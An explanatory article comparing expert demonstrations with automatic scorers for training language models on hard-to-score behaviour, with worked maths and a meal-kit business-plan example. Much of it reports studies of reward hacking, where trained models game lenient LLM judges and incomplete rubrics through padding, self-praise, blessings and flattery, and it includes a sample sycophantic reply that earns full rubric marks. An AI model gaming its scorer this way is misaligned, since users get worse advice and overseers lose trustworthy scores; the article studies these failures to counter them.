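# Expert demonstrations and automatic scores as ways to specify behaviour that is hard to score

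## Examples and scores as two ways to specify behaviour

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to continue a vast body of existing text, but this training alone makes a poor assistant. Given "What is the capital of France?", the model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). It learns to answer the question, and to do so in a particular manner, in a later stage called post-training. Before that stage can start, someone has to specify the behaviour, which means deciding which responses the model should give and putting that decision into a form that a training procedure can use.

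Behaviour can be specified with examples or with scores. An example, or demonstration, is a prompt paired with a response that the model learns to imitate. Qualified people may write the response themselves (expert-written), or they may correct and approve a draft by someone else or by a model (expert-reviewed). With scores, the model produces its own responses, a program or another model grades them, and training shifts the model towards responses that earned higher grades. In an O'Reilly article on post-training, Sharon Zhou attributes nearly everything that happens at this stage to some combination of the two.

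Either examples or scores can specify long division, but the choice between them matters more for a task like giving feedback on a business plan. Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a meal-kit business that forecasts 400 subscribers paying £50 a month and gives first-year revenue as £2.4 million. The correct figure is £240,000, and the planned rent and wages depend on the larger one. A good reply tells the user plainly and without contempt that revenue is out by a factor of ten, and helps with what to do next. Many fluent replies fail to do this. Some praise the branding and call the projections ambitious, which is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, while others point out the error but are contemptuous about it.

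### The two training objectives

Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model under this description, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is the policy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to train on demonstrations, looks for the θ that achieves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\big)\Big]$$

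Here D is the collection of demonstrations, y* is a demonstrated response, and y*_t is its t-th token. Training raises the probability of each token the expert used, given the prompt and what the expert had written so far. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as ordinary classification, with the next demonstrated token as the right answer each time. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions.

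Suppose the expert's reply to the meal-kit plan contains the words "ten times too high", and the model currently gives "ten" a probability of 0.02 at that point. If training raises the probability to 0.2, its logarithm rises from about −3.9 to about −1.6, and the objective improves by about 2.3. The same change in the probability of a comma would improve the objective by exactly as much, because the formula gives no extra weight to the words that carry the criticism.

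Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the expert's text with a number. The usual objective for language models is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The score r(x, y) applies to a whole response, and the responses now come from the model's current policy. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was before this training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that movement as the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of a response and the old one. β sets the weight of the penalty. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise the score.

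With unlimited training, the policy that maximises this expression gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two replies were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring reply becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. When β is small, a slight and possibly mistaken preference in the scorer can therefore almost entirely determine which reply the policy gives.

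A score also applies to any response the model could write, including kinds that nobody foresaw, while demonstrations cover only what somebody wrote down. Zhou counts this among the limits of SFT, because a model trained on examples of good behaviour, with none of bad behaviour, may still go wrong on prompts unlike those in the data.

The two objectives are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that the SFT objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. On their account, a model trained with SFT already contains an implicit score for each token. They extracted that score, used it for a further round of RL, and report better results than the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. Demonstrations therefore contain information about reward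 too. The more durable difference is where the information about good behaviour comes from, and the comparison table in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts training methods this way, by whether their supervision comes from a verifier, preferences or demonstrations.

### Four kinds of automatic scorer

During RL, the model produces too many responses for people to grade them all in practice, and the responses keep changing as it learns, so people can't grade them in advance either. The r in the formula is therefore nearly always an automatic scorer, meaning any program or model that grades responses without a person reading each one.

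A verifier checks an objective fact, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a sum is correct. Where one exists, it usually takes little effort to run and its results are hard to dispute, though Zhou points out that some are slow, since confirming that a proposed drug combination works may take years in a laboratory. For the meal-kit plan, a verifier could check that the reply contains the figure £240,000, but not whether the reply was kind.

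A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to predict how good people would find a response. Developers usually collect the judgements as comparisons, because one person's two out of five is another person's four, while "which of these is better?" gets steadier answers. The standard fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, supposes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

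$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of one point between the scores thus predicts that people choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of three points about 95 per cent. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess. They also allowed for human error by assuming that the person answers at random one time in ten.

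An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. It needs no new collection of human judgements and can assess qualities such as clarity or tone, but its biases can affect the model being trained. Zhou warns that if the judge scores long answers higher, the trained model will write long answers.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a response. The grader is commonly an LLM judge. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes how a rubric splits the desired behaviour into separate criteria, which the judge checks one at a time before the results are combined into a reward. A rubric for the meal-kit reply might give five points for saying that the revenue total is wrong, three for the corrected figure, two for a sensible next step and two for the absence of sarcasm. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that a verifier is a special case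 of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight one that a program can check by exact match or by running tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports work in which using verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

Rubrics are attractive for behaviour like candour because a list of criteria is easy to read, dispute and revise. But a reply could score all twelve points above and still be one that no decent adviser would send.

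### Scored data in the form of examples

Automatic scorers can also help select the data used for SFT. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, developers have the model write several responses to each prompt, rank the responses with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best ones with the ordinary SFT objective. The selection rule alone can change what the model learns to imitate. In Lambert's example, there are five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the top response for each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while keeping the top five of all twenty responses gives two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6.

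Zhou describes a version for code in which a model writes the same function 64 times, perhaps 40 attempts pass the tests, and the ten most readable are added to the training set. She thinks the result is better than what most human annotators would write for a task like that. The method cannot supply examples of anything the model never produces, however many attempts it gets.

The training step here is imitation, and the data looks just like expert demonstrations, but a scorer selected the responses. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, the selected replies to the meal-kit plan will be flattering, and SFT will train the model to copy them. To tell whether a model learned from experts or from a score, readers need to know who or what chose the responses, because the name of the training algorithm doesn't show this.

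### What makes a behaviour hard to score

A behaviour is hard to score if every available automatic scorer fails to rank responses as qualified experts do once a model has been trained to raise its score. People often use the term more loosely, to mean that a behaviour feels subjective.

Because the definition includes the word "available", whether a behaviour counts as hard to score depends on the date and the budget. Judges and rubrics keep improving, so a behaviour that was hard to score two years ago may not be now. The definition compares how scorers and experts rank replies, because a scorer that places good replies above bad ones is useful even if its numbers have no meaning on their own.

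The condition about training matters most. Suppose an LLM judge's scores match experienced advisers' ratings on a thousand existing replies to business plans, with frank replies scoring above flattering ones. A model is then trained against this judge. If the judge gives high scores to any reply that opens by announcing a serious flaw in the figures, the model may learn to open every reply that way, even when the plan is sound. The judge's scores would then no longer match the experts' ratings, although they did on the replies written before training. Training has reached over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while quality, as judged by experts, falls.

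People sometimes confuse behaviour that is hard to score with behaviour that is hard to demonstrate or hard to judge. A behaviour is hard to demonstrate if few or no people can produce it. It is hard to judge if even qualified people who take their time cannot reliably say which of two attempts is better.

The simulated backflip of Christiano and colleagues shows how far these can come apart. Their subject was Hopper, a robot in a physics simulator. They wanted it to do backflips, and said it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand that would bring them about. Imitation looked unpromising too, since people have trouble demonstrating movements for a body so unlike their own. But anyone can recognise a backflip. So a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from the choices while the robot trained against its predictions,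 and fresh clips went back to the person for comparison. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. (For this task the researchers did the comparing themselves; for most of the others, contractors did.)

By the definition above, the backflip is not hard to score, because a learned score worked even though writing one by hand was hard. How hard a backflip is to demonstrate also depends on the method. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a simulated backflip from one video plus human ratings, and used a hand-coded reward as a baseline. In that comparison, which allowed only 350 human annotations, the method of Christiano and colleagues produced a single backflip.

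A condolence letter is almost the opposite case. A thoughtful person who knew the dead man can write a good one, and readers can tell it from a bad one. Scoring it automatically is harder, because a cold letter can name the deceased, offer specific help and avoid cliché just as a good one does. Zhou discusses a similar commercial case, brand voice. She thinks examples scale more easily than rewards there because it is hard to write a function for "sounds like our brand".

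Even experts find research plans hard to judge. A good scientist can write one, but it may take a year of work to learn whether the plan was good, and reviewers may disagree until then. Using demonstrations does not remove this difficulty, because someone has to decide which scientists' plans are worth imitating.

| Task | To score automatically | To demonstrate | For experts to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
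| Long multiplication | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Simulated backflip | Feasible, after about an hour of human comparisons | Hard | Easy |
| Condolence letter | Hard | Easy for a good writer | Fairly easy |
| Feedback on the meal-kit plan | Easy for the sum, hard for the rest | Easy for an experienced adviser | Easy, if they check the sum |
| Research plan | Hard | Possible, with uncertain quality | Hard |

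The entries for the letter and the two plans are judgements, and a better scorer could change them.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that holds, a person can use scores to train a model to do things that the person cannot do, as with the backflip. Demonstrations, by contrast, require someone who already performs the task nearly as well as anyone could, and a model trained on them will not typically end up far better than its teachers.

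Computer science lends the assumption some support. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits each point in a network exactly once can take exponential time in the worst case, yet anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are hard to solve but easy to check in this way (the conjecture that P does not equal NP), and Leike and colleagues argue by analogy that many useful tasks are too. In one of their less formal examples, writing an excellent research paper takes expertise and hard work, while assessing one is often much easier, and peer reviewers do it routinely. The argument applies less well to a research plan because a plan, unlike a paper, doesn't yet have results to assess.

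They note an exception. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as giving it, because the judge has to know which answer is right. They argue that judging is again easier than answering once the user also asks for an explanation. They also concede that people cannot judge some outcomes unaided, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, and propose training assistants to help with the evaluation. For a fantasy novel, one assistant might summarise the plot and another check the flow of the prose.

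The weak point of scores is that an automatic scorer may not judge as well as a person. People can easily judge a condolence letter, but that is little evidence that a reward model can, and even less that it still can after another model has trained against it. Leike and colleagues list as a separate assumption that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and they call the exploitation of flaws in the learned reward possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Scores depend on this assumption as well as on the assumption that people can easily judge the behaviour.

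Demonstrations are useful because experts can often do well what they cannot reduce to criteria. An editor can fix a paragraph without being able to state the rule she followed. If she writes a rubric, it will contain only the part she can articulate, and training will optimise that part, whereas a paragraph she writes will show the rest as well. Zhou calls responses by skilled human writers the gold standard for SFT because the developer gets exactly the behaviour he asked for, though she adds that such writers are expensive and have bad days. Sun goes further and asserts that expert-crafted data are always of much higher quality than preference data, but his paper is a set of working notes and offers no measurement to support this. The RLHF Book leans the other way, saying that for instruction data in general, strong models now write better responses than most human writers can provide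 at scale. The two claims do not quite conflict, because an expert in the behaviour at issue is a higher bar than "most human writers".

Tacit skill is a problem for scores that rely on written criteria, such as rubrics and prompts that tell a judge what to look for. It is not a problem for reward models, because an editor who cannot state her rule can still say which of two paragraphs she prefers, and a reward model can learn from that. The RLHF Book gives the inexpressible nature of people's preferences as a reason for learning from human feedback. The objection to reward models has to be instead that the learned score may stop tracking her preferences when a model is trained against it.

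An adviser who has multiplied 400 by 50 by 12 can write the frank reply to the meal-kit plan in a few minutes and can rank other people's replies even faster. A rater who has skipped the multiplication doesn't know whether the plan contains an error. She may well choose a warm, well-written reply over an equally well-written one that reports the error, and a reward model fitted to enough choices like hers will also score the warm reply higher.

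## Checking whether an automatic score can be trusted

Not every rater checks the arithmetic, as the one who skipped the multiplication shows, so a developer must decide whose judgement a score should match before testing whether it does. For the meal-kit plan, the right judges are people who have advised small businesses and who will check the sum. With their help, the developer can test a scorer before training anything. The test takes experts' time, but it should come before the developer chooses between scores and demonstrations, because a scorer's failure is a good reason to collect demonstrations instead.

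### Agreement among the experts

The test needs prompts like those users will send, with several of the model's own replies to each. At least two experts rate every reply independently, without seeing the scorer's grades. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used 50 prompts with 16 replies each for short stories, and 60 prompts with 16 replies each for plans of experiments in AI alignment research. They found that a clean measurement requires roughly a thousand graded replies. Their "expert" was a language model, Claude Opus, so that many grades were easy to get. If people spend ten minutes on each rating, rating a thousand replies twice takes about 330 hours. A smaller sample can still reveal a scorer that hardly agrees with the experts, but it won't show which of two decent scorers is better.

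How well the experts agree with one another limits how well any scorer can agree with them. Suppose each expert's rating is an opinion that all the experts share plus a personal error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.49, a scorer that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would correlate at only 0.7 (the square root of 0.49) with one expert, and at about 0.86 with the average of three. It would still agree with each expert better than another expert does, because it makes no random errors. A grader's scores can also vary between readings of the same text. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100.

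Low agreement among experts is a problem for demonstrations too, since advisers who rank replies differently will probably write different replies. Sometimes experts disagree only because the developer asked a vague question, and they agree more on a second attempt with clearer instructions.

Agreement between the scorer and the experts has to be measured separately for each prompt, because training compares replies to the same prompt. Suppose the experts give two replies to an easy plan 8 and 9, and two replies to a difficult plan 2 and 3. The scorer gives the same four replies 9 and 8, then 3 and 2. The correlation across all four is 0.95, because both the scorer and the experts rate replies to the easy plan higher. But the scorer ranks each pair backwards, so a model trained on its scores would get worse on both plans.

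### The correlation between advantages

In the RL methods that most of the studies below use, the model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and the advantage of a reply is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm in question, also divides by the group's standard deviation.) Experts' ratings yield advantages in the same way. Ye and Benton measure a scorer by correlating the two:

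$$\rho \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\,A_{\mathrm{score}}\mid x\big]}{\sigma\big[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\mid x\big]\;\sigma\big[A_{\mathrm{score}}\mid x\big]}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt and y is a reply that the current model wrote. A_exp and A_score are the reply's advantages under the expert's ratings and the automatic scorer, and σ is the standard deviation within the group. The fraction is an ordinary correlation for one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts.

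For example, an adviser rates four replies to the meal-kit plan 8, 6, 3 and 3. The average is 5, so the expert advantages are 3, 1, −2 and −2. The scorer gives the same replies 7, 9, 6 and 2, with an average of 6, so its advantages are 1, 3, 0 and −4. The products of the paired advantages are 3, 3, 0 and 8, which average 3.5. Dividing by the two standard deviations, about 2.12 and 2.55, gives a correlation of 0.65 for this prompt. If the scorer had given all four replies the same score, the correlation would be undefined and the prompt would contribute nothing to training, so it is useful to count how often this happens.

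The reason for using advantages comes from a short derivation. Assume that one small training step changes the probability of each reply in proportion to its advantage under the scorer:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x)\approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\mathrm{score}}(x,y)$$

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the expert's rating and adding up gives the change in the average expert rating, J_exp:

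$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}}\approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\,A_{\mathrm{score}}\big]$$

The step should improve the model by the experts' standard if the average product is positive and make it worse if the average is negative. A scorer that does not produce a positive average is therefore useless for training.

A positive correlation is not enough to trust the score, partly because the derivation covers only one small step from the current model. It also assumes that training can adjust each reply's probability separately, whereas in a real network changing the weights alters the probabilities of many replies together. Ye and Benton observed training rounds in which the correlation was positive but the expert's score still fell. They also found that the correlation declines during training, and declines faster for scorers that are easier to exploit.

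The average over prompts can also hide a failure. Suppose a scorer rewards replies that report an error whether or not there is one, so its correlation with the advisers' judgements is 0.6 on plans that contain an error and −0.4 on sound plans. If four plans in five contain an error, the average correlation is 0.4, which looks acceptable, but training on the score would still make the model worse on sound plans.

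### What selection does to an imperfect score

Training on a score repeatedly selects high-scoring replies, and a simple example helps show how this affects quality. In the example, a reply's score is S = Q + B, where Q is its quality and B is a bias, meaning anything else the scorer rewards. Q and B are independent and standard normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model writes 16 replies, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

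The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and bias contribute equally to the score, so each rises by about 1.25 standard deviations on average, whereas selecting by quality itself would have raised quality by 1.77.

The scorer's correlation with quality is 0.71, and half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, however many replies the model writes. But this result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose one of the 16 replies contains something the scorer badly overrates, giving it a bias of 10. That reply gets the highest score almost every time. Since its bias is unrelated to its quality, its expected quality is the same as that of a reply picked at random, so choosing it gives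 an expected gain in quality of zero.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the probability density of a large bias b falls off as 1/b³, for instance, the expected quality of a reply with a high score s is roughly 3/s. A score of 10 then predicts a quality of about 0.3, compared with 5 under the normal model, and a score of 30 predicts about 0.1. With a heavy-tailed bias, the very highest scores are mostly evidence of a scoring error.

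The agreement test can easily miss a phrase that wrongly earns a high score. If such a phrase appears in one reply in 5,000, a test on 1,000 replies has an 82 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A training run that samples 100,000 replies will produce it about 20 times, and each time the high score makes the phrase more likely to appear again.

In both versions of the model, quality at worst stays flat, because the bias does not reduce it. Real biases often do reduce quality. If a scorer rewards length, for example, the padding that raises the score also makes the reply worse. The historical source for the resulting curve is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score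 rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

### Results in favour of scoring

Scores have nevertheless produced good models, even for tasks that no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric for each prompt. They report a relative improvement of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over a model trained on single overall grades from an LLM judge. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, so the model improved by criteria that qualified people chose. But a habit of covering every likely criterion would also raise scores on a benchmark graded by rubric, which makes the gain weaker evidence that the answers are better.

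The closest thing to the agreement test above comes from GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 collection of professional tasks such as legal briefs and engineering designs. Its automatic grader compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. OpenAI reported that the grader agreed with human experts about 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71 per cent of the time. The grader is therefore near the human level, but that level is not high, since chance alone would give about 50 per cent. The agreement was also measured on finished work, before anyone had trained a model to raise this grader's score, so it doesn't show whether the grader would still agree with experts after such training.

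In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on scores from a judge model of 32 billion parameters. They first trained the judge with RL on the small model's answers, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the correct verdict, as supplied by a stronger model. Unlike a conventional reward model, the judge reasons in writing before it gives a score. On a benchmark of creative-writing prompts, the small model's win rate was 14.7 per cent, against 8.5 per cent for the same model trained with a conventional reward model. When the training data were mathematics problems with hard-to-check answers, its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 43.4 per cent, against 36.0 per cent with the conventional reward model.

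The conventional reward model in that comparison had 8 billion parameters, so some of the advantage may come from size. Two of the conditions that Whitehouse and colleagues found necessary were that the judge be much more capable than the model it was training and that it learn from that model's own answers. Judges trained on other models' answers gave poor guidance. A developer training one of the strongest models available can meet the second condition but cannot find a much stronger judge.

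A learned scorer can help even where a verifier exists. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers on 750 attempts at 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. The best rule-based verifier passed no wrong answers but recognised only 68 per cent of the right ones, and the strictest recognised 10 per cent. A learned reward model with a lenient threshold recognised 92 per cent of right answers but also passed 46 per cent of wrong ones. The paper combines the two by using the verifier to sort answers into right and wrong, and the reward model only to rank answers within each group. On hard-to-check problems, a model trained this way scored 66.3, against 57.1 with the verifier alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The same method might suit the meal-kit reply, but the published gains are for mathematics only.

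### Judges that give credit too easily

In 2026 several groups followed rubric-trained models through training and checked the rewards against stronger judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which the reward can go wrong. The LLM judge may credit a criterion that the reply does not meet, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly and the rubric may be missing something. (They call the judge a verifier, though it checks written criteria and not only objective facts.)

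They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent of both.

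Agreement was 83 per cent, and wrongly granted credits made up only about 10 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts. But these mistakes made up a growing share of the credits gained during training, as the selection example would suggest. Mahmoud and colleagues took the credits a model had newly gained in each stretch of 25 training steps and counted how many all three panel members rejected. Under GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

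In about a third of the judge's 53,447 wrong credits, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one. In about a fifth, the reply was on topic but did not make the required point. The judge also gave credit for claims that it inferred from context but the reply never stated. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about one seventh as often. A rubric author can reduce the most common kind by putting only one requirement in each criterion.

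In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the whole course of training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its replies on a benchmark from outside the training data. In the medical run both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. In the science run Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By the end, every science reply reached the length limit, and late replies in general were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

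The gap between the two judges' scores proves little by itself, because one judge may be more lenient. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the shape of the curves. Adding a constant amount to one judge's scores would raise that judge's whole curve, but it couldn't make the other judge's curve turn downwards. They acknowledge that Claude's errors might change as the replies change, so they also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini was over-crediting.

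Neither experiment can show which bias caused the damage, because a real judge has many. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added chosen biases to an LLM judge's score, giving a bonus of 0.5 to any reply with a particular feature, such as certain words, blessings, self-praise or a special format. Qwen3-4B, trained on the combined score, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On medical questions, it started exploiting the bonus for blessings after 68 training steps and the one for self-praise after 460.

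Features that already tended to appear in successful replies spread fastest, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Announcing a flaw in the figures is one such feature, since the best replies do this on most plans that contain an error. Features that had little to do with good answers spread more slowly but could do more harm. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while a model trained without any bonus reached 47.4.

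Wang and colleagues also found that a second automatic test can miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where another LLM judge compares replies, a model that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. They suspect that the other judge happened to favour the same habits. Offline test results also looked good for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

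### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A perfect judge would solve the problems above, but a policy could still exploit the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three-model panel to compare the trained model's replies with the original model's. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

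Their explanation is that it is easier to list what a good reply contains than all the ways a reply can be bad. In the rubrics they analysed, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6 per cent. HealthBench's rubrics, written by physicians, are less imbalanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. A model trained on such a rubric can score well by writing more, and the replies did become longer, with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and nobody repeated that comparison with doctors, who might have minded the length less.

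The rubric below for the meal-kit reply is a fuller version of the one in the previous section. Each criterion is sensible, and an adviser might well approve the list.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the first-year revenue figure is wrong | 5 |
| Gives £240,000 as the correct figure | 3 |
| Says that the planned rent and wages depend on this figure | 3 |
| Suggests a next step | 2 |
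| Contains no insult or sarcasm | 2 |

Here is a reply that earns all 15 points:

> What a mouth-watering idea! The branding is gorgeous, and your confidence in the market leaps off the page. One bit of housekeeping: first-year revenue of £2.4 million is wrong and should read £240,000. Rent and wages depend on this line, so do glance at them when you have a moment. None of this should slow you down. Your next step is to sign the lease before somebody else takes the premises!

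The judge scored this reply correctly. The reply states the error, corrects it, mentions the rent and wages, proposes a next step and doesn't insult anyone. But it also gives bad advice, telling someone with a tenth of the expected income to sign a lease. A good reply would get the same 15 points, so if the two appeared in one group, they would have the same advantage and training would not favour the good one.

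The obvious fix is to require that the next step deal with the error, for example by redoing the costs before signing anything. A model could still put that advice after four paragraphs of praise. Requiring the reply to mention the error in its first two sentences would prevent that, but it would encourage the model to report errors in sound plans unless the rubrics for those plans penalised false alarms. Both fixes are worth making, but an adviser reading the reply above would have seen what was wrong with it immediately, without a rubric.

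### What the remedies repair

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy for wrongly granted credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss is consistent with an incomplete rubric, which a more accurate judge cannot fix. Price is also an obstacle. Yang and colleagues used their evaluation judge only at intervals because it cost at least 20 times as much as the one they trained with.

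Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, keeps the cheap judge and the rubric as they are. At each training step it removes a random portion of the criteria from the reward, usually 30 to 50 per cent, and scores all replies to the same prompt on the criteria that remain. A fixed template that satisfies "well organised" then earns points only on some steps. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not an established explanation, that this favours replies that are better in many ways. Suppose one reply leads its group by six points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both keep an average lead of three points. The standard deviation of that lead is 3 for the first reply and about 1.2 for the second, so the signal in favour of the first is much noisier.

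With dropout, which randomly removed about half the criteria at each step, Claude's grades late in training averaged 57.4 per cent in science, against 50.4 without it, and 30.1 per cent in medicine, against 28.2. Removing criteria of similar meaning together, so that a near-duplicate could not keep rewarding the same trick, helped a little more. Dropout barely changed the peak scores. In medicine, the best score at any point was 31.5 per cent with dropout and 31.2 without. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak, and in science the score still fell by 16 points. A developer who could see the peak and stop there would get most of the benefit without dropout. Dropout also cannot supply missing criteria, and because Claude was also grading against rubrics, these results do not show whether it helps with qualities that no criterion mentions.

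A way to tell when to stop training would therefore help. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less probable those replies are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score was still rising. But the signal tracks success by the rubric, so it can't detect when a model is improving by that measure but getting worse overall. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the step where exploitation began. In their six exploited runs, the agent's best version was off by 20 steps on average, with one error of 82. The agent doesn't propose a fix, and they tested it only on runs with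 a single planted bias.

A developer can also test a rubric before training starts by searching for flawed replies that it scores highly. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a reply that earns full marks but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This process runs for up to seven rounds. One example is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which would pass a rubric that checks only the name. Averaged over nine test sets, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two replies 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained with the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

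The revised rubrics in *Rubric Armor* can only be as good as the model that confirms the defects. If that model doesn't flag a cold condolence letter as defective, the rubric will still give the letter full marks. For hard-to-score behaviour, experts should write the attacks, or at least confirm them. An experienced adviser could probably write the reply about the lease in a few minutes.

### When a score is good enough to train on

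The 2026 results suggest that developers should check a judge against experts' ratings of whole replies, instead of the usual measure, agreement on individual criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of criteria, but the model trained on its scores still lost to the original model when replies were compared without the rubric. The experts should rate replies by their own standards, before they see a rubric.

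On ratings of that sort, a reasonable minimum is that the scorer correlates with an expert, prompt by prompt, about as well as a second expert does. This should hold for each important kind of prompt and not only on average, so the correlation for the sound business plans needs to be calculated separately.

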